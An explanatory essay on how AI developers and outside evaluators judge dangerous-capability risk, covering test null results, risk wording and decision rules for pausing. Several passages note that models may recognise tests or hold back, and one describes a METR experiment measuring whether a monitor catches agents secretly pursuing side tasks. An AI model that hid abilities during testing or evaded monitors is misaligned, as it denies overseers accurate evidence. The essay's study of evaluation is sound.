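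The other outcomes mostly suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group 69% managed to grow cells, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. People with AI also grew cells about six days sooner. Across the tasks, more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis only after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

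The trial also left out much of what a real attempt would involve. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. In the AI group, 40% never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial's results were also out of date almost immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in its last weeks, and participants had little time to use them. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls the state of its biology evidence a "zone of ambiguity" and complains that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are in.

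### Why clean results from capable models deserve less trust

Testers can only record the abilities they manage to bring out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a frontier model can do depends on the prompts, its tools and the setting. A tester who gives a model clumsy instructions or stops too early may record a failure where a more patient attacker would succeed.

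When models were too weak to do even the easy parts of a dangerous task, testers didn't need to draw out their full ability. But Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, and it has said that it can no longer use such tests to argue strongly that the risk is low. It doesn't think they make a strong case that the risk is high either.

Software tests have run into the same trouble. In June 2026 METR (2026), the non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR would have needed harder tasks to find the limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks,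 partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended task. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had written in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

Models may also recognise tests or hold back in them. Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has offered little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes its newest model's behaviour.

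When tests stop being informative, developers can survey their staff, as Anthropic did for its February 2026 risk report. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not automate research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish an employee who thought the chance was 40% from one who thought it was one in 1,000.

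Five of the 16 staff surveyed at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. It did not contact the people who had given the reassuring answer. The survey also stated that it would help decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five hard, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted, based on its own experiments with software developers, that people are good at judging how AI affects their work.

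METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the model's months of public use, not on the survey. In those months there was no credible report of the model automating a field of research. That is also a null result, and fairly strong evidence, because people would probably notice if a model took over most of the work in a scientific field. A lack of reports would be much weaker evidence about a danger that users have reasons to hide.

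### How recent system cards rule thresholds out

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for novel weapons, which covers models that could stand in for the few specialists a well-funded team now needs to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

Opus 5 exceeded a level that Anthropic had marked in advance as notable on both tests related to novel weapons, and overall it did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic still ruled out dangerous capability in this field because it had already judged that Mythos 5 fell short, and other evidence showed Mythos 5 to be the stronger model there. It therefore used only automated tests on Opus 5, with no expert attempts to draw out dangerous help and no trials with human participants.

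In June, Anthropic described its conclusion about Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, also put that model below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the new model below the threshold on the grounds that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it.

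Comparing a new model with one the developer has tested thoroughly is sensible and avoids repeating expensive trials. But any mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one, and small differences between successive models can add up to a large one. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem with aircraft software, where engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two programs were and so could not say how far one program's record applied to the other.

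In November, Anthropic did use human participants to assess Mythos 5.2. Passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe teams working with the model on scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how novel an idea was. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each of these cards, agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold. But he wanted to know what score would have counted as crossing it, and doubted that the method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. The question about the score is more damaging, because if no realistic result would have changed the verdict, dangerous models pass as often as safe ones, as in the last row of the table above.

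Anthropic concludes that its models have not reached the threshold for automated AI research because it sees no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI, and because the models are not close to replacing its researchers. Mowshowitz rejects this conclusion for Mythos 5.2, pointing out that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. He has a good point, since that estimate cannot exclude a true figure of 2. METR (2026) also considered whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and was uncertain but thought it unlikely.

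### What makes a null result strong

No test is perfect, as developers can fairly point out, but a test doesn't have to be perfect for Bayes' rule to apply. The one that missed 30% of dangerous models was still very useful. However, assessors seldom know how often their tests miss such models.

A team can estimate how often its test misses dangers by planting known ones and counting how many the test catches. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which AI agents pursued a second task alongside their official one and METR measured how often a monitoring model detected this. Suppose a team plants 20 dangers and its test catches them all. By the rule of three, the test might still miss up to 15% of dangers, so a model that had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test could still have a chance as high as 1.7% after passing. If the test catches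 100 out of 100, that figure drops to about 0.35%. These bounds hold only if real dangers are no harder to find than planted ones, which is a reason to have someone outside the testing team plant them.

In a trial with people, the detection rate is the statistical power, which researchers can publish next to the result, as Hong and colleagues did. They suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials, so that the next team doesn't overestimate how many novices will finish. For staff surveys, METR recommends more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%". Testers can also try hard to bring out a model's abilities. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training and one with its safeguards removed, and reported the highest score on each test.

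Outside replication helps most when the outsiders have enough time and access to reach a different answer. METR (2026) had ten business days with Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic's system card described the outside findings as "consistent with" the company's own conclusion about AI research, but METR had stated that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

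METR got much deeper access for a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have an independent opinion, but cannot check whether they would interpret the evidence the same way.

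## How wording changes what readers conclude

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent said he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that this shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department.

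Kent drew up a chart that gave each phrase a range of odds. Many colleagues ignored it or laughed at it, and he gave up trying to make it official. He also wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Readers would then know to make contingency plans, unless analysts had used "possible" for so many trivial events that readers no longer paid attention to it. A survey described in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

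### Official scales

Other organisations have since adopted scales like Kent's. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tells its authors which phrase to use for which probability. A 2015 directive does the same for American intelligence analysts.

| Phrase, or nearest equivalent | Sherman Kent's chart | IPCC | US intelligence |
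|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | above 99% | 95–99% |
| Likely | 63–87% | above 66% | 55–80% |
| About even | 40–60% | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | below 33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 2–12% | below 10% | 5–20% |

An American intelligence analyst would call a 15% risk "very unlikely", while an IPCC author would call it "unlikely". Their scales for putting probabilities into words are also too coarse for catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would apply to both a one-in-200 risk and a one-in-ten-million risk.

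The IPCC and the US intelligence community both rate confidence separately from likelihood. IPCC authors can state their confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Intelligence Community Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a level of confidence and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. Someone who reads "low confidence that the model is dangerous" could conclude that the model is probably safe, when the assessor only meant that the evidence was thin.

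### How people read the climate panel's words

Readers may not follow a published probability scale. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked them to estimate the probability that the report's authors had in mind in each. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the official scale whenever they liked. Two more groups saw numbers beside each phrase, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)", with one group shown the official ranges and the other narrower ones.

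When the text gave no numbers, participants' median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, although the IPCC uses the phrase to mean less than 10%. Their median reading of "unlikely" was also 33%. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

Access to the official scale helped only slightly. When participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought "very unlikely" could mean, 7.5% of those with the scale gave a range wholly within the official one, compared with 4.6% of those without it. Putting the numbers next to the words in the sentence worked better, cutting the share of estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41% and lowering the median for "very unlikely" to 17%.

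To balance the test, the researchers had reworded a few sentences into double negatives that were unusually hard to read, such as a claim that heatwaves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the data in *Never Say “Not”* and found that negative wording made people's interpretations worse.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages. It collected almost 11,000 responses, according to Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample, people took the phrases to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and including numbers in the text again helped. Budescu also recommends changing the scale to fit ordinary usage. Ranges based on Americans' everyday use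 of the words matched about 40% of British and Australian readings, compared with 26% for the official ranges.

When a risk is small, this kind of misreading makes it seem more likely than the authors meant. But the same phrases can also lead people to be less careful.

### Phrases that point towards or away from an event

Two phrases can express similar probabilities and still lead to different choices. "A possibility" draws attention to the chance that something will happen, and "uncertain" to the chance that it won't. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) studied how this affects decisions, including whether to try a medical treatment. Teigen (2025) summarised the result in a lecture on his career, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, saying that people favour a treatment that has "some possibility" of helping, but not one whose benefit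 is "somewhat uncertain".

In another experiment, Teigen described two forecasters. One called it "possible" that oil would reach $20, and the other called it "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told a different group that oil did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two-thirds chose the one who said "possible". People gave that forecaster credit for pointing toward what happened, even though the word suggested a lower probability.

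Safety assessors can call a harm "unlikely" or say there is "a small probability" of it. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared such phrases in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, 301 British residents gave "unlikely" an average probability of 19% and "a small probability" 15%. They then chose a reason to complete a sentence about a possible flood. When the sentence used "unlikely", 91% chose a reason why the flood would not happen, such as distance from the river, compared with 43% when it used "a small probability".

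In a later experiment, 802 people each read one version of an IPCC projection about global warming reaching 3°C.

| Wording | Scientists expected to agree, out of 100 | Readers who focused on it happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

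Wording therefore also affected how well supported the claim seemed. An assessor who writes "unlikely" may seem to contradict other experts. Using a number can still steer readers toward one outcome, because "10–33%" drew attention to the warming about as strongly as "a small probability" did.

The effect on worry was less consistent. The four wordings in the table produced about the same level of concern, but in another experiment, with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

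There is some evidence that wording affects decisions too. In *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020), participants played someone deciding whether to take precautions. Those who read positive phrases like "a small probability" failed to take needed precautions less often than those who read the IPCC's negative phrases. Participants thought the negative phrases were more useful for making a decision, but they trusted the positive ones more and placed less blame on the people who had used them when a decision turned out wrong.

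People can overestimate a risk when asked for a number and still prepare too little for it. The people studied were mostly members of the public, though, and executives who regularly read risk reports might react differently.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Assessors may leave out their doubts for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether this fear is justified. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, India's tigers or global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a minimum and maximum, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

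On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The drop for the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the report's writers was 4.55 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.58 with a range and 4.19 with the verbal caveat. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four of the experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. The effects on trust in the source were 0.03 standard deviations for a range and 0.21 for a verbal caveat.

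In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment on the BBC News website answered questions. Some versions of the article gave the rate only as 3.9%, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

The comparison between words and numbers is not quite fair, because a range shows readers how wrong the figure might be and the verbal caveat doesn't. It is reasonable to trust a figure less when its limits aren't stated. It is more worrying that people barely responded to the amount of uncertainty. In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the range, and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot", but neither change significantly affected how uncertain the figure seemed. In the third experiment, adding only the word "estimated" had no noticeable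 effect. An assessor who reports a wide range may therefore need to explain that it is wide.

In later experiments, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) told some participants that the evidence for a health claim was of high quality, told others that it was of low or uncertain quality, and told a comparison group nothing about quality (*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making in a public health context*). People who heard that the quality was low or uncertain trusted the claim less and relied on it less in their decisions. Those who heard that it was high reacted much like those who heard nothing. If saying nothing about quality has the same effect as saying it is high, an assessor with weak evidence gains credibility by not mentioning the weakness.

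### The Columbia slide

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers had to tell NASA's managers how serious the damage might be. One slide was headlined "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The engineers meant that their computer model had tended to overestimate damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles in earlier tests. At the bottom of the slide, under several levels of bullet points, they noted that the flight was "significantly outside" the conditions of those tests. The foam that hit the wing had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the test pieces.

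The tests could not show whether a piece 640 times as large was safe or dangerous, but the headline sounded reassuring. Managers concluded that the strike did not threaten the flight. On 1 February, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven crew members died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) printed Edward Tufte's analysis of the slide. Tufte, an expert on presenting data, pointed out that the engineers had used "significant" or "significantly" five times without giving it a clear meaning. The board wrote that it was "easy to understand how a senior manager might read this PowerPoint slide" without realising that lives were at risk. It also criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers.

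A single accident cannot show how much the slide mattered, because no other group of managers saw a clearer one. NASA's managers had other reasons to be relaxed. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights that landed safely, and many managers regarded these strikes as a maintenance problem. They had also failed to follow up engineers' requests for pictures of the wing. The slide dealt with tiles, but the foam had broken a panel on the wing's front edge. A clearer slide might have led to more questions, but the managers could still have reached the same conclusion.

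### Common phrases in AI assessments

None of the experiments above used an AI assessment, so applying them to one is an inference.

Anthropic has described the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low", a phrase with no agreed numerical meaning. If people take "very unlikely" to mean one in three, some of them may well take "very low" to mean a few per cent when the assessor means one in 100,000. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) found that readers interpret the same phrase differently depending on how severe the event is. Readers might therefore take "very low" to mean one number for a software fault and another for a pandemic.

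**"Cannot rule out"** draws attention to the danger, much as "possible" does. Teigen told a class of students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a top prize of $1,000, then asked them to complete the sentence "It is possible to win …". 80% wrote $1,000. When he asked what it was "almost impossible" to win, they again wrote $1,000. Similarly, an assessor could truthfully say both that a risk is very low and that nobody can rule it out. Teigen also found that people tend to complete sentences about what "can" happen with the most extreme outcome available, so "cannot rule out" may make readers think of the worst case. The phrase would be more useful under Kent's rule, as a signal that the danger is important and the assessor has no basis for an estimate, but it stops being a useful signal if it appears in every report.

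An assessor who writes that a model "does not cross the threshold" gives a yes-or-no answer and leaves out how close the model came. Like "unlikely", the phrase draws readers' attention to the absence of danger. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added "with some uncertainty", which is close to the vague caveat that reduced trust the most in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. Readers learn that there is doubt, but not how much. "We think there is a 5–20% chance that the model is above the threshold" would be more informative and would make it more natural to ask whether to pause. An assessor should write this only if the evidence supports those figures, because a made-up range would mislead readers in a different way.

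Readers who see the phrase "no evidence of" may assume that someone has searched thoroughly. The experiments on the quality of evidence suggest that they will keep assuming this unless the assessor tells them otherwise.

A decision-maker also has to compare these phrases with the company's rules on when to pause, and those can be just as vague.

### Advice on briefing executives

Barrett and colleagues recommend using a diagram with short written explanations to present confidence in a safety case to an executive who has little technical knowledge but has to approve or stop a model. The diagram would show the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far independent experts agree, and the calculated confidence in the conclusion. In their example, the calculated figure is low, which they think should prompt the executive to ask questions.

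The executive should also know exactly what the claim means, including what counts as an "unacceptable" risk. In a signed statement, the evaluator would explain why the evidence is sufficient or insufficient, confirm that they have looked for reasons to doubt the claim, and name the evidence that could prove it wrong. A signature doesn't make the judgement correct, but having to name that evidence would prevent the evaluator from simply writing "no evidence of danger".

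Barrett and colleagues also advise stating the chance that harm will happen, such as 10%, rather than the 90% chance that it won't, because the second may encourage people to take risks. This fits the findings on "a small probability" and "unlikely". However, an assessor who picks a wording because it makes readers cautious is influencing the decision, so giving both figures would be fairer.

They recommend testing such visuals in randomised trials with the people who will use them, and keeping the designers out of the feedback sessions. They did not report a trial of their own diagram, so it is unclear whether executives who saw it would decide differently from those who read one sentence.

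## How much confidence is enough to continue

An executive can understand a safety assessment and still not know whether the evidence is strong enough to continue. More testing may improve the evidence, but how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim "inductive risk", and they disagree about who should decide how much of it to take.

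### Who judges how bad a mistake would be

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid this decision:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

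Rudner argued that scientists make ethical judgements in their work as scientists, because how much evidence they need before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, we rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. On this view, an assessor who writes that a model "does not cross the threshold" has already decided how much doubt to tolerate, perhaps without noticing.

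The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. A given probability that the batch is clean could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits both. AI companies are in a similar position when they use one set of tests to decide about internal use, release and further training.

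Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. He conceded that his view doesn't resemble science as people know it, since textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probability.

Heather Douglas raises a more practical difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*: researchers make value judgements long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the rats' livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the last count, made in 1990. The seven pathologists could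 not agree on every slide, so they took majority votes. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result of that count.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide healthy makes dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancerous. The first pathologist's mistakes harm the public, while the second's make industry pay for needless regulation. A stricter standard for statistical significance likewise produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. A larger study could reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

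People who test AI models must decide whether a half-correct answer about a pathogen counts as a success, and when to stop looking for a better prompt. These choices affect any probability estimate before it reaches the executive deciding whether to continue the research.

Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is still useful here. The pathologists could have reported that four of them saw cancer in a slide and three did not, which would have left more of the decision to regulators. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, maintains that Douglas never refuted Jeffrey's objection. But even a scientist who reports only probabilities has to choose which experiment to run. Assessors can at least disclose such choices and show how different ones would change the result.

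### The break-even risk

Once there is a probability, the simplest rule for using it compares average gains and losses. Suppose continuing gains B if the system is safe and loses L if it isn't, while stopping gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance of disaster, continuing is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive only if

p < B / (B + L)

Jeffrey gives the example of a man deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The man is 80% sure that the ice will hold, and he would enjoy skating as much as he would hate getting wet. The highest risk he should accept is therefore 50%, so he should accept the 20% risk of falling in. If falling in would be 999 times as bad as skating would be good, the highest risk he should accept is 0.1%.

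The same calculation can start from a limit and work out the ratio of harm to benefit it implies. A developer that sets a 0.1% limit on the probability of catastrophe treats the catastrophe as 999 times as bad as losing the project's benefits. People who would never agree on a limit may find it easier to argue about that ratio.

B and L are measured against what would happen if the project stopped. If stopping would leave patients without a treatment, B includes what they would lose. If a competitor would cause the same disaster anyway, stopping prevents less harm, so L is smaller.

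The right value for p is the total risk, including the chance that the safety argument is wrong. The developer in the earlier example claimed a risk of 0.1% when the total was about 0.6%, so it would appear to meet a 0.1% limit while actually exceeding it.

Nobody can measure L precisely for a catastrophe, but a rough range may be enough. If L is between 99 and 9,999 times B, the limit is between 1% and 0.01%. A project with a 5% risk should stop wherever the limit falls in that range.

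### What a pause is worth

The break-even rule treats the choice as "continue now" or "stop for good". A pause adds the option of finding out more first.

Suppose B is 1, L is 99 and the risk is 2%. The limit is 1%, so continuing at once is a bad bet:

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1

Now suppose a test would catch 80% of dangerous systems and pass every safe one. The developer pauses, runs the test, and continues only if the system passes. There is a 98% chance that the system is safe and passes, and a 0.4% chance that it is dangerous and passes anyway:

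0.98 × 1 − 0.004 × 99 ≈ 0.58

Stopping for good is worth zero, so testing is worth 0.58 before accounting for losses from delay. The project could lose up to about 60% of its benefits during the pause and still be worth resuming if it passes the test.

A worse test could make the pause pointless. If the test caught only half of the dangerous systems, the risk after a pass would still be just above 1%, so the developer would have to stop regardless of the result.

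Pausing can also be worthwhile when the risk is already below the limit. At a risk of 0.5%, continuing at once is worth 0.50, but testing first is worth about 0.90. Showing that the risk is acceptable is therefore not enough to justify continuing today, since an inexpensive test might make the project much more worthwhile.

The break-even rule doesn't account for how confident assessors are in their risk estimates. Two projects might each have a 2% risk. In the first, assessors understand the danger well, and the 2% reflects chance events that no test could predict. In the second, it reflects ignorance about something that a month of work would reveal. The rule gives the same answer for both, but only the second project would benefit from a pause for testing.

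All of this assumes that the developer will act on the result. If the developer would continue the research even after a failed test, the test has no effect on the decision, however accurate it is.

### When nobody can justify a single probability

Assessors may have no good grounds for choosing 0.5% over 3%. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for such cases that doesn't require a probability for each hypothesis, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In the example above, the worst result of continuing is −99 and the worst result of stopping is zero, so under this rule the research should stop. That would be true even if everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was below one in a trillion.

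Wald showed that someone who follows this rule is in effect playing against an opponent who picks the most unfavourable probabilities. Jeffrey called the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right, but noted that nobody had explained when.

A milder version of the rule uses the highest probability the evidence allows. With B at 1 and L at 99, continuing is worth 1 − 100p, so if the risk could be as high as 3%, the worst-case value is −2 and the developer should stop. But assessors can nearly always widen the range a little, and the wider it is, the more often the rule forbids continuing.

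The decision theorist Brian Hill, in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2019), defends the idea that when more is at stake, people should act on beliefs they hold with more confidence. This gives a way to decide how wide the range should be. Assessors can usually be more confident in a wide range than in a narrow one, so higher-stakes decisions have to allow for a wider range.

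Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, ask how decision-makers could use the IPCC climate panel's confidence ratings. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, gives the panel's best estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 3°C. The panel has high confidence that the warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. On this approach, a planner with little at stake could rely on the 5°C ceiling, while one designing a city's flood defences might have to allow for more.

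Suppose that assessors of an AI system give the following estimates, with B at 1 and L at 99 as before.

| Confidence in the estimate | Risk of disaster | Value of continuing at the highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.2–0.9% | 0.1 |
| High | 0.05–3% | −2 |

A company might face two decisions that rest on this evidence. In one, it stands to gain $1,000 or lose $99,000. In the other, it stands to gain $1 billion or lose $99 billion. The break-even risk is 1% in both cases because it depends only on the ratio of B to L. Under Hill's approach, medium confidence might be enough for the small decision, but the large one might require high confidence, so a company with only medium confidence would have to wait.

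The purpose of the pause would then be to bring the top of the high-confidence range below 1%. The best estimate might stay at 0.5% throughout.

No formula sets how much confidence each level of stakes requires, so someone has to decide. Hill treats this as a matter of how cautious the decision-maker is, so the answer still depends on the kind of value judgement Rudner described. If the stakes are human extinction and the required confidence is close to certainty, the range may always include an unacceptable risk, which would make the rule hard to distinguish from Wald's.

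An orthodox statistician would object that the company should weight the possible risks by how plausible they are and use the average. By that rule, if the average were 0.7%, the company should go ahead in both cases. Hill would answer that the weights need support, which sometimes nobody can provide.

Critics also doubt that assessors could supply such ranges. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the climate panel could not coherently apply a related proposal by the same three researchers, and that trying to do so could mislead readers. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defend the proposal as a way to make the panel's findings more consistent and more useful for decisions. AI assessors would probably find the proposal even harder to apply, because they have far less evidence than climate scientists and no established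 way to rate it.

### Precaution and the victims of delay

Many laws and treaties on risky technology draw on the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a mild form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Every rule described so far is compatible with this form. Stronger forms forbid an activity until someone has shown that it is safe.

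The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing. Stopping has dangers too, so the principle forbids both stopping and continuing. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market to protect people from side effects also keeps it from people it would have cured, who are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them.

Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that counts only the dangers of acting. It is weaker against the break-even rule, which includes the victims of delay in B. It also doesn't show that the possible harms of delaying and acting are equally large. A six-month pause usually loses about six months of benefits, while an irreversible disaster destroys everything that would have followed. Sunstein himself favoured special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

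### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have tried to work out how long such delays should last. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. In its illustrative example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and a sector already using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back.

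Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance of one. With these numbers, the estimate falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being unable to abandon it, so the sectors that could do the least damage should adopt it first.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points. The better technology spreads more slowly because they assume that its capacity for harm grows along with its power. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a short delay matters less. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

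In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. For example, under the break-even rule with B at 1 and L at 99, society should accept a risk of up to 1%, but a company that would suffer only a tenth of the loss would accept up to 9%.

The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on the assumptions and are not forecasts. The most questionable assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms appear only once people use the technology.

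Gans's model has two periods. Suppose using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 5 each time. On average it loses 0.5 per period, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would refuse it. Now suppose that full use in the first period would reveal whether AI is harmful, and that the planner could then withdraw it. The first period still loses 0.5 on average. But there is a 70% chance that AI turns out to be harmless and brings another 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.63 if the planner values that period at 90% of the first. The total is 0.13, so it is worth going ahead to learn. If the planner couldn't withdraw AI afterwards, not starting would be better.

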